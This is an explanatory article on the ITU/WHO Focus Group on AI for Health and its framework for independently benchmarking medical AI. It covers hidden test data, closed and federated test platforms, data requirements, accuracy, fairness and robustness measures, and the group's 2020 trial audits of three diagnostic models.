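# The ITU/WHO Focus Group on AI for Health: its framework for assessing the safety and performance of medical AI

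## The Focus Group and its plan for assessing medical AI

The ITU/WHO Focus Group on AI for Health (FG-AI4H) was an international expert group that worked from July 2018 to September 2023 on a standardized framework for assessing artificial intelligence (AI) that diagnoses illness, sorts patients by urgency (triage) or supports treatment decisions. Two United Nations agencies ran the group: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which sets technical standards for communication networks, and the World Health Organization (WHO). Their plan centred on a test in which a trusted third party would run a finished model on medical cases that its developer had never seen. The third party would then pass promising models on to clinical evaluation.

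### The problem of in-house testing

A developer who tests a medical AI model in-house chooses both the test cases and the method. ITU's *Artificial intelligence for health evaluation considerations* (2023), the Focus Group's main report on testing, describes several problems with this. Outsiders cannot see how the developer ran the test, and the cases may cover only a narrow range of patients. Developers also collect and select their cases differently, or program the same procedure in different ways. A hospital therefore has no good reason to prefer a model with a reported accuracy of 95% to another company's model with 92%.

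Such models were easy to build, which added to the difficulty. In *AI & Benchmarking*, a talk at the group's third meeting, Salathé (2019) pointed out that the software for training neural networks is generally free and that training takes no medical expertise, so anyone with good data can produce a model. These models circulated as code, papers and apps, with no established way to compare them. Salathé called this a "Wild West" and asked how a regulator was supposed to deal with it.

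Lee (2019), a senior editor of *The Lancet*, observed in *AI for Health* that published studies of medical AI often lacked external validation, which is a check on data from a separate source. Many also lacked clinical endpoints, meaning outcomes that matter to patients. Medical statisticians and data scientists also defined performance differently. Focus Group participants noted in *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors* (2020) that AI symptom checkers had no agreed framework of assessment, unlike new drugs and surgical procedures. Even among the AI health tools that the US Food and Drug Administration authorized between 2016 and 2022, 43.4% lacked reported clinical validation data, according to *Stakeholder-centric participation in large language models enhanced health systems* (2025).

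### Founding and organization

The idea of a joint project came up in May 2018 at AI for Good, an ITU conference in Geneva. On 20 July 2018 ITU's Study Group 16, a standards committee for multimedia that also covers digital health, approved the Focus Group's mandate. ITU's *Terms of Reference* (2018) gave the group two years from its first meeting, with the option of an extension, and required it to approve its reports by consensus. The group first met at WHO headquarters in September 2018. Thomas Wiegand of the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (Fraunhofer HHI) in Berlin chaired the group. It met in cities including New York, Shanghai, Zanzibar and Brasília until the COVID-19 pandemic moved its meetings online.

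According to ITU's *Onboarding document*, anyone could take part free of charge and needed only an ITU user account. To propose a new medical use, a person answered eleven written questions and presented the idea at the next full meeting.

The Focus Group divided its work between working groups and topic groups. Working groups handled matters that affect every medical use of AI, such as ethics, regulation, data handling, assessment methods and clinical evaluation. Topic groups each took one medical use, such as malaria detection, radiology or falls among the elderly, and defined a benchmark for it, consisting of a fixed task, a test data set and a set of measures for comparing models. ITU's *Shaping ethics, regulation and standardization in AI for health*, the group's final report, records seven working groups, 24 topic groups, 19 full meetings and 36 completed numbered reports, which the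 group called deliverables.

Competing companies took part in the same topic groups. Staff from Ada Health and Healthily, which both make symptom-checking apps, edited the document on symptom assessment. Such people know where the products fail, but they were also helping to write the tests that their own companies' products would face. In the evaluation report, ITU acknowledges part of this problem and calls for, in the long term, a clear process for qualifying the experts who construct test data and measures, and a thorough review of their work. It adds that someone must decide who appoints these experts, since every medical field has conflicting schools of thought.

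The Focus Group closed on 30 September 2023, and its work passed to the Global Initiative on AI for Health, which ITU, WHO and the World Intellectual Property Organization had launched that July. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, became popular shortly before the group closed, and according to ITU's final report, the group did not address them. The group's framework suits models with one or a few specific tasks, such as finding a disease in an image or assigning a risk score.

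### What the group wanted to standardize

*Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health* (Salathé, Wiegand and Wenzel, 2018), the founding white paper, limited the group's work to standardizing the assessment of medical AI. The group would not specify the AI algorithms themselves, standardize medical data formats or set performance criteria for the hardware that runs the models.

This was possible because a test needs only a model's inputs and outputs. A diagnostic model turns information about a patient, such as an image or a list of symptoms, into an answer, such as a code from WHO's International Classification of Diseases. An examiner with data on patients whose diagnoses are confirmed can give the model each patient's information and count how often its answers match the diagnoses. The developer does not have to reveal how the model works, which helps companies protect their trade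 secrets.

For each medical field, Salathé and colleagues wanted the group to find test data and establish how well a human professional scores on them. The group would then set the rates an AI system must reach, one for supporting a clinician's decision and another for operating alone. It would also define acceptable ways to fail, such as alerting a human operator whenever the system's confidence dropped below a threshold. The qualities to be measured included accuracy, reproducibility, robustness (how well a model keeps its performance when something disturbs its input), absence of bias, and how well people can understand the model's workings.

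The group presented its plan to the medical profession in a *Lancet* commentary, *WHO and ITU establish benchmarking process for artificial intelligence in health* (Wiegand, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2019). Its eight authors came from WHO, *The Lancet* and research institutes in Germany, Switzerland and China. Fraunhofer HHI's *Artificial Intelligence for Health* (2019), which announced the commentary, described the process then in preparation. The topic groups would agree on the condition to diagnose and the output they expected from a model, and would draw confidential test data from several sources to cover different populations and healthcare systems. The institute also recommended giving the same task to a human expert, such as a pathologist, and to an expert with AI assistance. Testing an expert with AI assistance is closer to ordinary practice, where a clinician usually sees the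 model's output and then decides.

The working group on Data and AI Solution Assessment Methods (WG-DAISAM), here called the assessment methods working group, had to work out how to score the models. ITU's *WG on Data and AI solution assessment methods (WG-DAISAM)* (2019) sets out its remit. The group was to identify the categories in which to assess a model, such as performance, stability or transparency, then specify concrete methods for each and comment on their benefits and limits. It was to do the same for the data, where the categories might include balance, representation and measurement quality. A different working group, on data and AI solution handling, was responsible for writing the software. The assessment methods working group later ran the trial audits, which were practice runs of the draft process on real models.

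### The deliverables and their legal standing

Five deliverables matter most for testing models. ITU's *Overview of the FG-AI4H deliverables* (2023) describes their scope and status when the group closed.

| Number | Subject | Final status |
|---|---|---|
| DEL5.1 | Conditions that data must meet before the group accepts them for a benchmark | Approved |
| DEL07 | The evaluation cycle, independent benchmarking and the design of a test platform | Approved |
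| DEL7.2 | How to test an AI model on a computer, before any trial with patients | Approved |
| DEL7.3 | Assessment methods, in particular how to find and reduce bias | Archived, never approved for publication |
| DEL7.4 | Clinical evaluation of AI systems | Approved |

DEL7.3, the assessment methods working group's reference document, dealt more directly with scoring methods than any other part of the plan, but it was archived and never became an official output. Two companion documents, DEL7.1 on the evaluation process and DEL7.5 on the assessment platform, were also archived.

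The approved deliverables are not binding, so regulators, hospitals and developers can choose whether to follow a document such as DEL07. Each deliverable carries a note that it is an "informative" publication and that mandatory provisions, such as those in ITU's formal standards (ITU-T Recommendations), are outside its scope. A Recommendation may cite a deliverable only in its bibliography. The group's mandate was more ambitious and included open benchmarks "targeted to become international standards", but the group could only hand its 36 deliverables to Study Group 16 as material for future standards.

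### The evaluation cycle

In DEL07, ITU organizes the assessment of a model as a cycle. Eye disease can serve as an example. It was one of the two applications that Wiegand (2018) showed at the first meeting, in *ITU / WHO Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health*. Suppose a company has built a model for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. The model takes a photograph of the retina and returns either "disease" or "no disease". The case and its figures are invented.

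The company built the model from training data, thousands of retina photographs with the correct answers. During training, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit those answers. A high score on the same photographs would prove little, because the model may have memorized them. A fair examination needs test data, which are separate cases not used in training. It also needs ground truth, the answers the examiner treats as correct, which usually come from medical experts.

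**Defining the task and intended use.** The model might screen adults with diabetes in general practices, where no eye specialist is present, or give a specialist a second opinion. These uses carry different risks, and nobody may notice a screening mistake for years. DEL7.4 therefore calls for a definition of the intended benefits and a description of the potential harms (ITU, 2023, summary).

**Choose the measures.** A model of this kind can make two errors. A false negative is a diseased eye that it passes as healthy, and a false positive is a healthy eye that it flags as diseased. Two measures capture them:

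- Sensitivity is the share of diseased eyes that the model flags: true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives).
- Specificity is the share of healthy eyes that it clears: true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false positives).

Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs of eyes, 100 of which show the disease. If the model flags 90 of the 100 diseased eyes, its sensitivity is 90%. If it clears 855 of the 900 healthy eyes, its specificity is 95%. The overall percentage of correct answers can hide a difference between sensitivity and specificity. A model that always answers "no disease" would be right in 900 of the 1,000 cases, but its sensitivity would be zero.

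Developers can usually trade sensitivity against specificity. Many models produce a score, and the developer picks the cut-off above which a case is classified as disease. A lower cut-off catches more patients with the disease but produces more false positives. DEL07 warns that clinicians may come to distrust a model with too many false positives and ignore it, which would undo the benefit of high sensitivity. It also cautions that technical criteria can be clinically irrelevant and recommends that medical experts help design the test.

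**Specify and collect the test data.** DEL07 asks the organizers to define the population of interest, then work out how many cases they need from each group within it, for example by age, sex or smoking habits. For the retina model, the test data would include photographs from different clinics and cameras, because models often do worse at sites and on devices that are new to them. The organizers then check whether the photographs are of good quality, realistic and representative of the population of interest.

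During the benchmark, the model processes the test photographs, and separate software compares its answers with the ground truth. Ideally, a trusted third party operates the platform and the developer never sees the test data. If the scores are good enough, the model moves on to the next stage.

The benchmark comes before any clinical trial because it is fast, puts no patient at risk, and can be repeated. Trials are slow and expensive, but they are controlled experiments whose participants should resemble the population of interest. DEL07 states that AI benchmarks have mostly lacked this discipline. The competitions in which researchers compare models have great influence on the field but almost no quality control, and many do not state a population of interest. DEL07 recommends having other experts review the design of a benchmark and then publishing it. *Towards International Standards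 for the Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Health* (Wenzel and Wiegand, 2019) likewise presented benchmarking as a complement to established assessment procedures.

**Evaluate clinically.** Clinical evaluation, for example a randomized controlled trial, examines whether the system is safe, effective, usable and worth its cost in practice. A model that scores well on stored photographs may still fail in a busy practice, where staff may take blurred pictures or patients may miss the eye appointments made because of the model's results. The evidence for insisting on this step is fairly strong. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (2026) cites a systematic review of 62 published AI models for COVID-19 that found none fit for clinical use, largely because the training data did not match the test data and nobody had validated the models prospectively, on new patients as they arrived.

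**Monitor the system in use, and revise the test.** After deployment, the people responsible for monitoring watch for unusual results and report them to the developer, the hospital and, where necessary, the authorities. Monitoring also improves the test, because a sampling plan can cover only the influences its designers thought of, and DEL07 acknowledges that there will be "unknown unknowns". For example, if monitoring showed that the retina model fails on patients with cataracts, whose clouded lenses blur the photograph, the organizers would add such patients to the next test set.

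A model goes through the cycle again after each software update, and models that keep learning from new data need especially frequent tests. DEL07 warns that a self-learning model might get worse and lose its permission to operate from one day to the next, so a cautious company will sell a frozen version, and patients will miss out on any improvements the model could have made by learning. The proposed solution is an automated platform that retests each new version and checks that its performance has not dropped substantially. This would ease the problem only as long as the test data stayed secret through many rounds of testing.

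## Testing on data the developer never sees

In DEL07, ITU asks organizers testing medical AI to withhold both the test inputs and the correct answers. The Focus Group called such cases undisclosed test data. ITU rejects the arrangement used in some data science competitions, where participants receive the inputs and organizers withhold only the answers.

A developer who has the test inputs can recreate the answers. In the retina example, the company could pay eye specialists to grade the 1,000 test photographs, then train its model on them until it reproduced the specialists' grades. This is overfitting, or fitting a model so closely to particular data that it does worse on new data. The model would score almost perfectly on the benchmark but might fail on photographs from another clinic. Even without grades, the photographs would show the developer which mix of cases to prepare for. Privacy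 is a separate reason not to hand out medical records.

### The closed environment

DEL07's main design puts the model and the test data together on a platform that a trusted third party runs. A test has six steps:

1. The organizers publish the task with a description and a deadline. Developers also receive a small imitation of the test software, with sample inputs, so that they can check whether their model will run.
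2. The developer uploads the trained model as a package over an encrypted connection, with documentation and a list of the software it needs.
3. The platform starts a new container, which is an isolated compartment on a server, and installs the model there. The container has no connection to the internet, so the model cannot send test cases out. It also has no connection to other containers, so one company's software cannot read another's.
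4. The platform feeds in the cases without their answers, and the model returns an output for each.
5. Separate code, which the model cannot interfere with, compares the outputs with the ground truth and calculates the scores.
6. The platform reports the scores to the organizers and the developer.

This protects the patients' data from the developers and the developers' trade secrets from one another. But everyone has to trust the operator, who holds both. Small leaks are also possible. If a package crashes, its developer needs to know why, but an error message that quoted a patient's record would disclose part of the test set.

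Running such a platform is expensive. ITU favours a private data centre, where the third party alone holds the data and the models. Most developers will submit just before a deadline, so the operator must pay for enough servers to handle the rush, even though many will sit idle afterwards. Renting servers by the minute from a cloud company would be cheaper, but ITU considers it less secure.

### What repeated scores reveal

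The scores returned from the container also reveal information about the hidden test data. In leaderboard probing, a developer makes repeated submissions and uses their scores to learn about that data. ITU's *Artificial intelligence technical test specification* (2023), the group's DEL7.2, warns that some measures are vulnerable to this and that "dummy models" can reveal properties of the undisclosed data.

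In the retina example, a developer could first submit a dummy model that always answers "no disease". If it scores 90%, the developer knows that 10% of the photographs show the disease. The next dummy gives the same answers but calls the first photograph diseased. If the score rises to 90.1%, that photograph shows the disease, and if it falls to 89.9%, it does not. After 1,000 such submissions, one for each photograph, the developer would have the complete answer key without having seen any of the images. Shuffling the photographs before each run would stop this particular method.

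Even an honest developer can end up with an inflated score through luck. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a test set has 1,000 cases and a model's true accuracy is 85%. Its measured accuracy will vary with the cases that happen to be in the test set. The standard error, which is the typical size of this variation, is

√(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.011, or about 1.1 percentage points.

Now suppose the developer submits 100 versions, all equally good and with independent errors. The highest score will be, on average, about 2.5 standard errors above the true value. That puts it at about 87.8%, which is 2.8 points too high and almost as large an error as the gap between the 95% and 92% models that a hospital might be comparing. With five submissions, the expected error would be about 1.3 points. With 100 submissions and 10,000 cases, it would be about 0.9 points.

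Assuming independent errors exaggerates the effect of luck, because versions of one model tend to fail on the same cases. But a developer who uses each score to decide what to change next can overfit more than luck alone would allow.

ITU therefore wants organizers to be able to limit how often a developer may submit to a task, but it does not recommend a number. A strict limit conflicts with two other parts of the plan. In the founding white paper by Salathé and colleagues, the platform returns results so that developers can improve their models, and the evaluation cycle calls for a new test after every software update. The white paper also allowed for a pass or fail result instead of a ranking, which would reveal much less about the test data. ITU also repeats a suggestion from the machine-learning literature to hold back an additional test set for one final evaluation.

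### Testing over an interface

For companies that do not want to upload a model containing their trade secrets, DEL07 includes a variant in which the model stays on the developer's computer. The platform sends cases to the model over the internet and receives its outputs for scoring. The topic group on symptom assessment chose this design.

The company runs its model on its own computer, so it receives the test inputs and can store them, have people label them and train the next version on them. ITU concludes that organizers need new test data for every run. They must also test all competing models at the same time, because a company could otherwise collect the cases with one model and enter a better-prepared one later. If the platform sends the cases one at a time in random order, each competitor may enter only one model, since a case that reached one model early could help another of the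 competitor's models.

This takes a lot of expert time because someone has to collect and annotate every new set of cases. ITU suggests that algorithms might generate some of the cases, though it can only hope they would be realistic. Organizers also cannot see what produces the answers, so they have to trust that the company is testing the version it sells.

Commercial language models raise the same problem when outsiders can reach them only through the provider's servers. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 language models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, such as which medicines the state subsidizes and under what conditions. Epstein, a general practitioner, published 30 questions and withheld the other 112 because published test questions tend to end up in developers' training data.

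For 25 of the models, Epstein used a service that passed the questions to the providers with data collection switched off. The other three, all from Anthropic, ran in October 2026 through a subscription without that setting, so the company received all 112 held-out questions without this protection. Epstein acknowledges that nobody can guarantee they will stay out of its future training. The paper gives no evidence that any company has trained on them. To check for this later, Epstein proposes adding a canary string to the public questions, a unique sequence of characters that a model is unlikely to know unless it trained on them. Epstein also proposes publishing a digital fingerprint of the held-out set for the same purpose.

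The 25 protected runs were not safe by DEL07's standard either. Switching off data collection relies on the provider to honour the setting, whereas a closed container blocks the connection. Epstein also ran the models on largely the same questions in July, September and October, while DEL07 would have required new questions each time.

### Sending the model to the hospitals

Hospitals may be willing to test a model on their patients' records but unwilling or legally unable to release them. In federated testing, the organizers send the model to each hospital, where it runs on the local records, and the hospital returns only the results. This lowers the risk of a data breach and saves the hospitals the work of preparing records for transfer.

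The model is now more exposed, because copies run on many computers that its developer does not control. ITU warns that someone at a hospital might extract the code, reconstruct some of the training data from the model, or build a copy by feeding in many inputs and recording the outputs. It also warns that a data provider with a competing product could secretly make its test cases harder, for example by adding noise designed to mislead other models. ITU recommends sealed containers, a log of how often each one is used, and a check that every model has processed the same cases.

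MedPerf, an open platform designed by the non-profit association MLCommons, puts this idea into practice. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. A committee defines the task, and each hospital then downloads three kinds of software container. One converts the hospital's data to a common format and checks them, another holds the model, and the last calculates the scores. The central server stores neither patient data nor model code, and receives a score only after the hospital has approved it. This approval protects patients but would also let a hospital suppress a result it disliked. Protection for the models was still in development in 2023.

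The platform's largest reported use was a competition for models that outline brain tumours on MRI scans. The organizers sent 41 models to 32 institutions on six continents. Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* that the federated approach gave them more than four times as many test cases as an earlier competition had. Most models did well at most sites, but their performance dropped at several. Even the top-ranked model failed on some patients, including some at hospitals that had also supplied training data. A small test set from a few hospitals could easily have missed these failures.

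Running all 41 models on 100 patients took 86 hours in total on a single graphics processor. Setting up the software took several weeks, however, because every hospital had different equipment and the organizers had to solve problems remotely through log files, emails and video calls. Five institutions could run only some of the models, and the organizers left four institutions out of the ranking because too many results were missing. After the competition, Zenk and colleagues screened the ground-truth outlines for major errors, but only 16 institutions could share their cases for this purpose.

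Karargyris and colleagues also want MedPerf to support models that companies offer only over the internet. The container would then hold only a connection to the company's server. They argue that some of these services guarantee compliance with privacy law. That may settle the legal question, but the test cases would still leave the hospital and reach the developer, which is a weakness of any test over an interface.

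### Requirements for the test data

The Focus Group also needed rules for deciding which data to accept. ITU's *Data requirements* (2023), the group's DEL5.1, divides them into mandatory, conditional and recommended criteria. The main ones are:

| Subject | Status | What the data provider should supply |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Mandatory | Who collected and labelled the data, where and why, and who owns them now |
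| Collection method | Mandatory | A description detailed enough for independent institutions to collect more cases in the same way |
| Annotation | Mandatory | Validation of the data and the answers by an independent specialist |
| Secrecy | Mandatory | Who has had access or will have it, how the data are stored, and consent to keep them undisclosed |
| Law and interests | Mandatory | Compliance with privacy and copyright law, and a declaration of conflicts of interest |
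| Patients' rights | Conditional, for data from people | Written informed consent, approval by an ethics committee where applicable, and a procedure for anonymizing or pseudonymizing the records |
| Bias | Recommended | A description of potential biases |
| Size | Recommended | Enough cases for a statistically valid result |

Bias and size are only recommended criteria, which is odd because a small or biased test set can make a benchmark misleading. Another mandatory criterion, that the data be "suited for benchmarking", could have covered both, but ITU left the working groups and topic group leaders to define it.

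The rule on independent validation is easier to defend. Epstein wrote all the AusClinBench answers alone, and no other clinician had reviewed them when the paper appeared. One answer, on how long to treat a teenager after acute rheumatic fever, came from a 2017 review that a 2020 guideline had superseded. Nineteen of the 28 models lost the point for giving the current answer, and eight earned it with the outdated one. Epstein later found and corrected the mistake. Outsiders cannot spot such an error when a benchmark's cases are secret, so the organizers have to find it themselves.

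Data donors who also develop AI present a problem that DEL5.1 does not solve. Testing their models on their own data would be invalid, because the donors know the answers. Excluding them from the benchmark would make them less willing to donate. The organizers could pool data from several donors and test each model only on the others' data, but this would tempt donors to contribute cases that are as difficult as possible, or even wrongly annotated, to hurt their competitors. ITU leaves this to the topic groups' leaders too.

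Collecting representative data takes planning. ITU points out in DEL07 that more data do not always help, because they can still be the wrong data. A sampling scheme lets organizers search for the particular patients they lack, such as female smokers in their seventies. Without one, a dataset can contain the wrong patients. In a review of COVID-19 models that ITU quotes, 16 of 62 papers used the same set of pneumonia images for comparison, and those images came from children aged one to five. A model could tell them apart from images of adults with COVID-19 just by recognizing children. Even a good scheme will miss what ITU calls "unknown unknowns", which only monitoring after deployment can reveal.

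Scanners and their built-in software leave traces in images. A model may come to depend on these traces and then do worse on images from unfamiliar devices. In DEL7.2, ITU therefore recommends testing whether a model performs equally well on data from different hardware and software.

Organizers also need enough cases in each group they want to assess. The 1,000 photographs in the retina example include only 100 diseased eyes, so the standard error of a 90% sensitivity is 3 points. For a subgroup with ten diseased eyes, it would be more than 9 points, which would make the result almost useless.

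### Products that companies will not hand over

Research competitions usually involve models built for the occasion. But ITU concedes that companies cannot always submit their commercial products, because these contain valuable intellectual property and are difficult to pack into a container.

Testing over an interface answers this objection most directly because the company hands over nothing, but the organizers then have to replace their test data after every run. Federated testing helps little, since the company still has to package its product and must trust many hospitals instead of the single operator in the closed design.

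Recent comparisons suggest that many companies do not take part even when independent researchers invite them. Rudnicka and Owen (2025) invited the makers of 25 commercial systems for detecting diabetic eye disease, and eight took part. The Ophthalmologist's *World-first platform sets new standard for fair and transparent AI evaluation* describes how the team built a secure research environment and ran each system on 1.2 million images from a London screening programme, an arrangement close to DEL07's closed design. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* reports a similar study in Tanzania, in which only four of the 26 systems the researchers identified met the study criteria, agreed to take part and allowed open publication of their results.

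Researchers can get more cooperation from vendors by letting them see the test data. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* evaluated software that detects bleeding inside the skull. The researchers sent the scans to the three vendors and collected the outputs. Two vendors still asked for anonymity. A hospital choosing between products would learn little from such a test, because it could not tell which of those two companies produced which results.

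## Measuring accuracy, fairness and robustness

Once a model has processed the test cases, the organizers need measures to score its answers. ITU's *Quality Criteria* (2019), an early draft from the assessment methods working group, lists more than a dozen, to be chosen according to the type of problem and model. The retina example shows how the common measures differ. The model flags 90 of the 100 diseased eyes and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 healthy ones.

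| Measure | Definition | Retina example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct answers ÷ all cases | 945 ÷ 1,000 = 94.5% |
| Recall (another name for sensitivity) | Diseased eyes flagged ÷ all diseased eyes | 90 ÷ 100 = 90% |
| Precision | Diseased eyes flagged ÷ all eyes flagged | 90 ÷ 135 = 67% |
| F1 score | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.77 |

Accuracy is misleading when a disease is rare. In this example, a model that always outputs "no disease" is only 4.5 percentage points less accurate than the working model. *AI metrics for radiology practice* lists alternatives for such cases, including the F1 score and balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Balanced accuracy is 92.5% for the working model and 50% for the model that always outputs "no disease".

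The ROC curve shows the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity by plotting sensitivity against the share of healthy eyes wrongly flagged, for every possible cut-off. The area under this curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased eye scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC helps to compare models whose developers chose different cut-offs. But a hospital uses only one cut-off, and the AUC does not show how many patients the model misses at that cut-off.

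Assessing a model that outlines a structure in an image, such as a tumour, requires a measure of how much its outline overlaps with an expert's. The Jaccard index is the area inside both outlines divided by the area inside at least one of them. Suppose the expert marks 100 pixels of a 10,000-pixel image and the model marks 120, including 80 of the expert's. The Jaccard index is 80 ÷ 140, or 0.57. Accuracy would be 99.4%, because almost all of the image is background.

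In DEL7.2, ITU notes that established measures treat easy and hard cases alike, and suggests giving more weight to hard ones. It also notes that an accurate model may still make its mistakes with high confidence, so a less accurate model with more realistic confidence figures could be more useful. For chatbots and other systems whose output cannot be summarized in a single number, ITU recommends using human raters and agreeing beforehand on how many there will be and how to combine their opinions.

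### Tests borrowed from software engineering

DEL7.2 also draws on methods for testing ordinary software. The Focus Group's benchmark is a black-box test, which means the tester checks only the outputs and never looks at the code. ITU expects most tests of medical AI to work this way, partly because of trade secrets and partly because people can hardly interpret a large neural network even with full access to it.

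Some principles of software testing fit AI models less well. One is that an unchanging set of tests eventually stops finding new errors. A benchmark needs fixed test data to keep scores comparable, so its organizers have to choose between comparability and finding new faults. Software testers also measure coverage, the share of a program's code that their tests run. This means little for a neural network, because the same few lines of code process every input. ITU cites a case in which tests ran 100% of the code but activated only 34% of the network's neurons.

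Metamorphic testing helps when collecting enough labelled cases is impossible or too expensive. The tester changes an input in a way that should not change the answer, then checks whether the output stays the same. For example, a slightly brighter photograph of the same retina should lead to the same diagnosis. The tester does not need to know whether the patient has the disease, so this method also works on unlabelled images. But it only tests consistency, and a model that always answers "no disease" would pass, so metamorphic tests have to accompany tests against ground truth.

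### The 2020 trial audits

The main evidence on how these methods work in practice comes from the first round of trial audits. *ML4H Auditing* (Oala, Fehr and colleagues, 2020) describes how the working group's test engineers applied the draft process to three real models. They chose models whose developers could share both the model and test data.

The process had four steps:

1. **Transmit.** The developer sends the model and the data.
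2. **Understand.** The test engineers study both, with the help of a questionnaire that the developer fills in. Its seven sections cover basic information, intended use, development data, legal aspects, ethics, evaluation measures, and caveats.
3. **Audit.** The engineers and the developer examine the model for bias, robustness and interpretability, meaning how well people can understand what its answers depend on.
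4. **Report.** The engineers enter the results in a standard template.

| Model | Input | Test data | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy, yes or no | Photograph of the retina | 848 photographs, half with the disease | Sensitivity 89.2%, specificity 89.9% |
| Alzheimer's disease, yes or no | Volumes of brain regions from MRI scans, age and gender | 196 people | Sensitivity 79.1%, specificity 81.9% |
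| Type of white blood cell, to help diagnose leukaemia | Microscope image of one cell | 18,365 images in 15 categories | Sensitivity and precision above 90% for categories with more than 400 images |

The developers supplied the test cases, and Arun Shroff of Xtend.AI, the company behind the retinopathy model, co-wrote the paper, so these were not independent tests on undisclosed data. The retinopathy model's report card describes a set of 4,240 images, with 80% for training and 20% for validation, and lists no separate test set. The validation share comes to 848 images, the same number as in the audit, and the developer's validation scores are within one percentage point of the audit's. The engineers may therefore have scored the model on images that the developer had already used to monitor its training.

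The test set also made the model look more precise than it would be in a screening programme. According to ITU's *Summary* (2020), participants at a Focus Group workshop had already pointed out that a disease may be more or less common in a test database than among real patients. Half the photographs in the test set showed disease, and the model's precision was 89.8%. If only 10% of patients had the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of about 50%, so about half the patients it flagged would not have the disease.

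The questionnaire took developers between half an hour and two hours to complete, and it exposed some of the most serious problems. The retinopathy developer gave early detection as the intended use. Oala and colleagues objected that a model that only classifies eyes as normal or diseased does not detect an early stage. The developer had made this worse by grouping mild retinopathy with normal eyes in the training labels. The developer had also removed photographs too poor to grade, which make up 10–20% of the images. Several fields on the finished report card, including benefits and harms, still read "TBD" (to be determined).

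The Alzheimer's model had a similar mismatch. Its developers wanted to give clinicians a probability for each of several diagnoses, including mild cognitive impairment, a less severe loss of memory or thinking. But they had left out 1,472 of the 2,254 records, or 65%, because those people had mild impairment or another diagnosis, and they did not mention this in their questionnaire answers. That left the easier task of telling people with Alzheimer's disease from people with normal cognition, and adding the mild cases reduced performance significantly. The developers had not kept any test data aside either, so the engineers audited a version they had retrained themselves, using 75% of the remaining records for training and the other 25% for testing.

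To see what the answers depended on, the engineers used software that highlights the most influential parts of an input. For the leukaemia model, it highlighted the white blood cell, not the red cells around it, as one would hope. For the retinopathy model, the highlighted areas were too noisy to group into patterns, so the engineers advised the developer to investigate. These tools were also hard to apply because many did not work with the older software behind the leukaemia model.

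### The fairness test

A model can have a good overall score and still fail one group of patients. To check for this, Oala and colleagues used Aequitas, an open-source program that calculates an error rate for each group and divides it by the rate for a reference group, here the largest one. Aequitas classifies only a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair.

One of the error rates was the miss rate, or false negative rate, which is the share of people with the disease whom the model clears. The Alzheimer's records came from two research collections, ADNI and EDSD. The published rates imply the following counts:

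- ADNI: 9 missed ÷ 59 people with the disease = 0.15
- EDSD: 10 missed ÷ 32 people with the disease = 0.31

The ratio is 2.05, far outside the accepted range. But the samples are small, so chance could explain the gap of 16 percentage points, which is about 1.7 times its standard error, short of the usual threshold of about two. The paper's confidence intervals for the two rates are too narrow. Their widths fit only if the calculation counted everyone in each collection, including healthy people, but a miss rate covers only people who have the condition.

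The age groups show the problem more clearly. Only seven people were aged 50 to 59. Their miss rate was 0.50 and the ratio 2.33, which looks like strong evidence of bias, but the figures imply that four of the seven had the disease and the model missed two. If it had missed one, the ratio would have been 1.17 and Aequitas would have classified the result as fair.

The program can mark down even a perfect result. In the retinopathy audit, the model made no mistakes among the six people who had had diabetes for 30 years or more, so their ratio was zero, which is outside the accepted range.

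The verdict also depends on which error rate is used. The engineers also calculated the false omission rate, the share of cleared patients who have the disease, which a patient needs to know to judge whether to trust an all-clear. Among people who had had diabetes for 11 to 19 years, the retinopathy model had a lower miss rate than in the reference group (0.07 against 0.10) but twice the false omission rate (0.20 against 0.10). The two rates diverge because retinopathy was more common among these people. The published figures imply that about three quarters of them had it, compared with half of the reference group.

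Aequitas can only compare groups that are labelled in the data. The engineers could not run it on the leukaemia images because these came without patient information. Aequitas also could not reveal the most important exclusion in the Alzheimer's data, because nobody with mild impairment was left to compare.

### The robustness test

To test robustness, the engineers disturbed the retina photographs in 16 ways, such as blur, noise and changes in brightness, each at three levels of severity. They then calculated a corruption score for each type of disturbance. If E₁, E₂ and E₃ are the model's error rates at the three levels, and E₀ is its error rate on the clean photographs, the score is

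[(E₁ − E₀) + (E₂ − E₀) + (E₃ − E₀)] ÷ (E₁ + E₂ + E₃).

The formula in the paper's appendix has no brackets and could also mean subtracting the clean error only once, but the published results fit only this version. The clean error was 0.2232. For elastic distortion, which warps the image slightly, the three error rates add up to 0.7252:

(0.7252 − 3 × 0.2232) ÷ 0.7252 ≈ 0.08.

For frost, they add up to 2.9643, and the score is 0.77. Dividing each sum by three gives the average error:

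| Disturbance | Average error | Corruption score |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic distortion | 24% | 0.08 |
| Brightness | 49% | 0.55 |
| Motion blur | 51% | 0.56 |
| Defocus blur | 62% | 0.64 |
| Gaussian noise (random grain) | 91% | 0.75 |
| Frost | 99% | 0.77 |

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, whose 2019 benchmark supplied the disturbances, recommended calculating the score by dividing a model's error by that of a baseline model on the same disturbed images. That way, a disturbance that ruins every model's performance does not count heavily against any one of them. Oala and colleagues had only the tested model and its test data, so they divided by that model's own error instead.

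As a side effect, the change can make a worse model look more robust. The retinopathy model's score could never exceed 0.78, because the model already failed on 22% of the clean photographs. A model that failed on half of them could not score above 0.5, even if it failed on every disturbed image. The scores can therefore rank disturbances for one model but are poor for comparing models.

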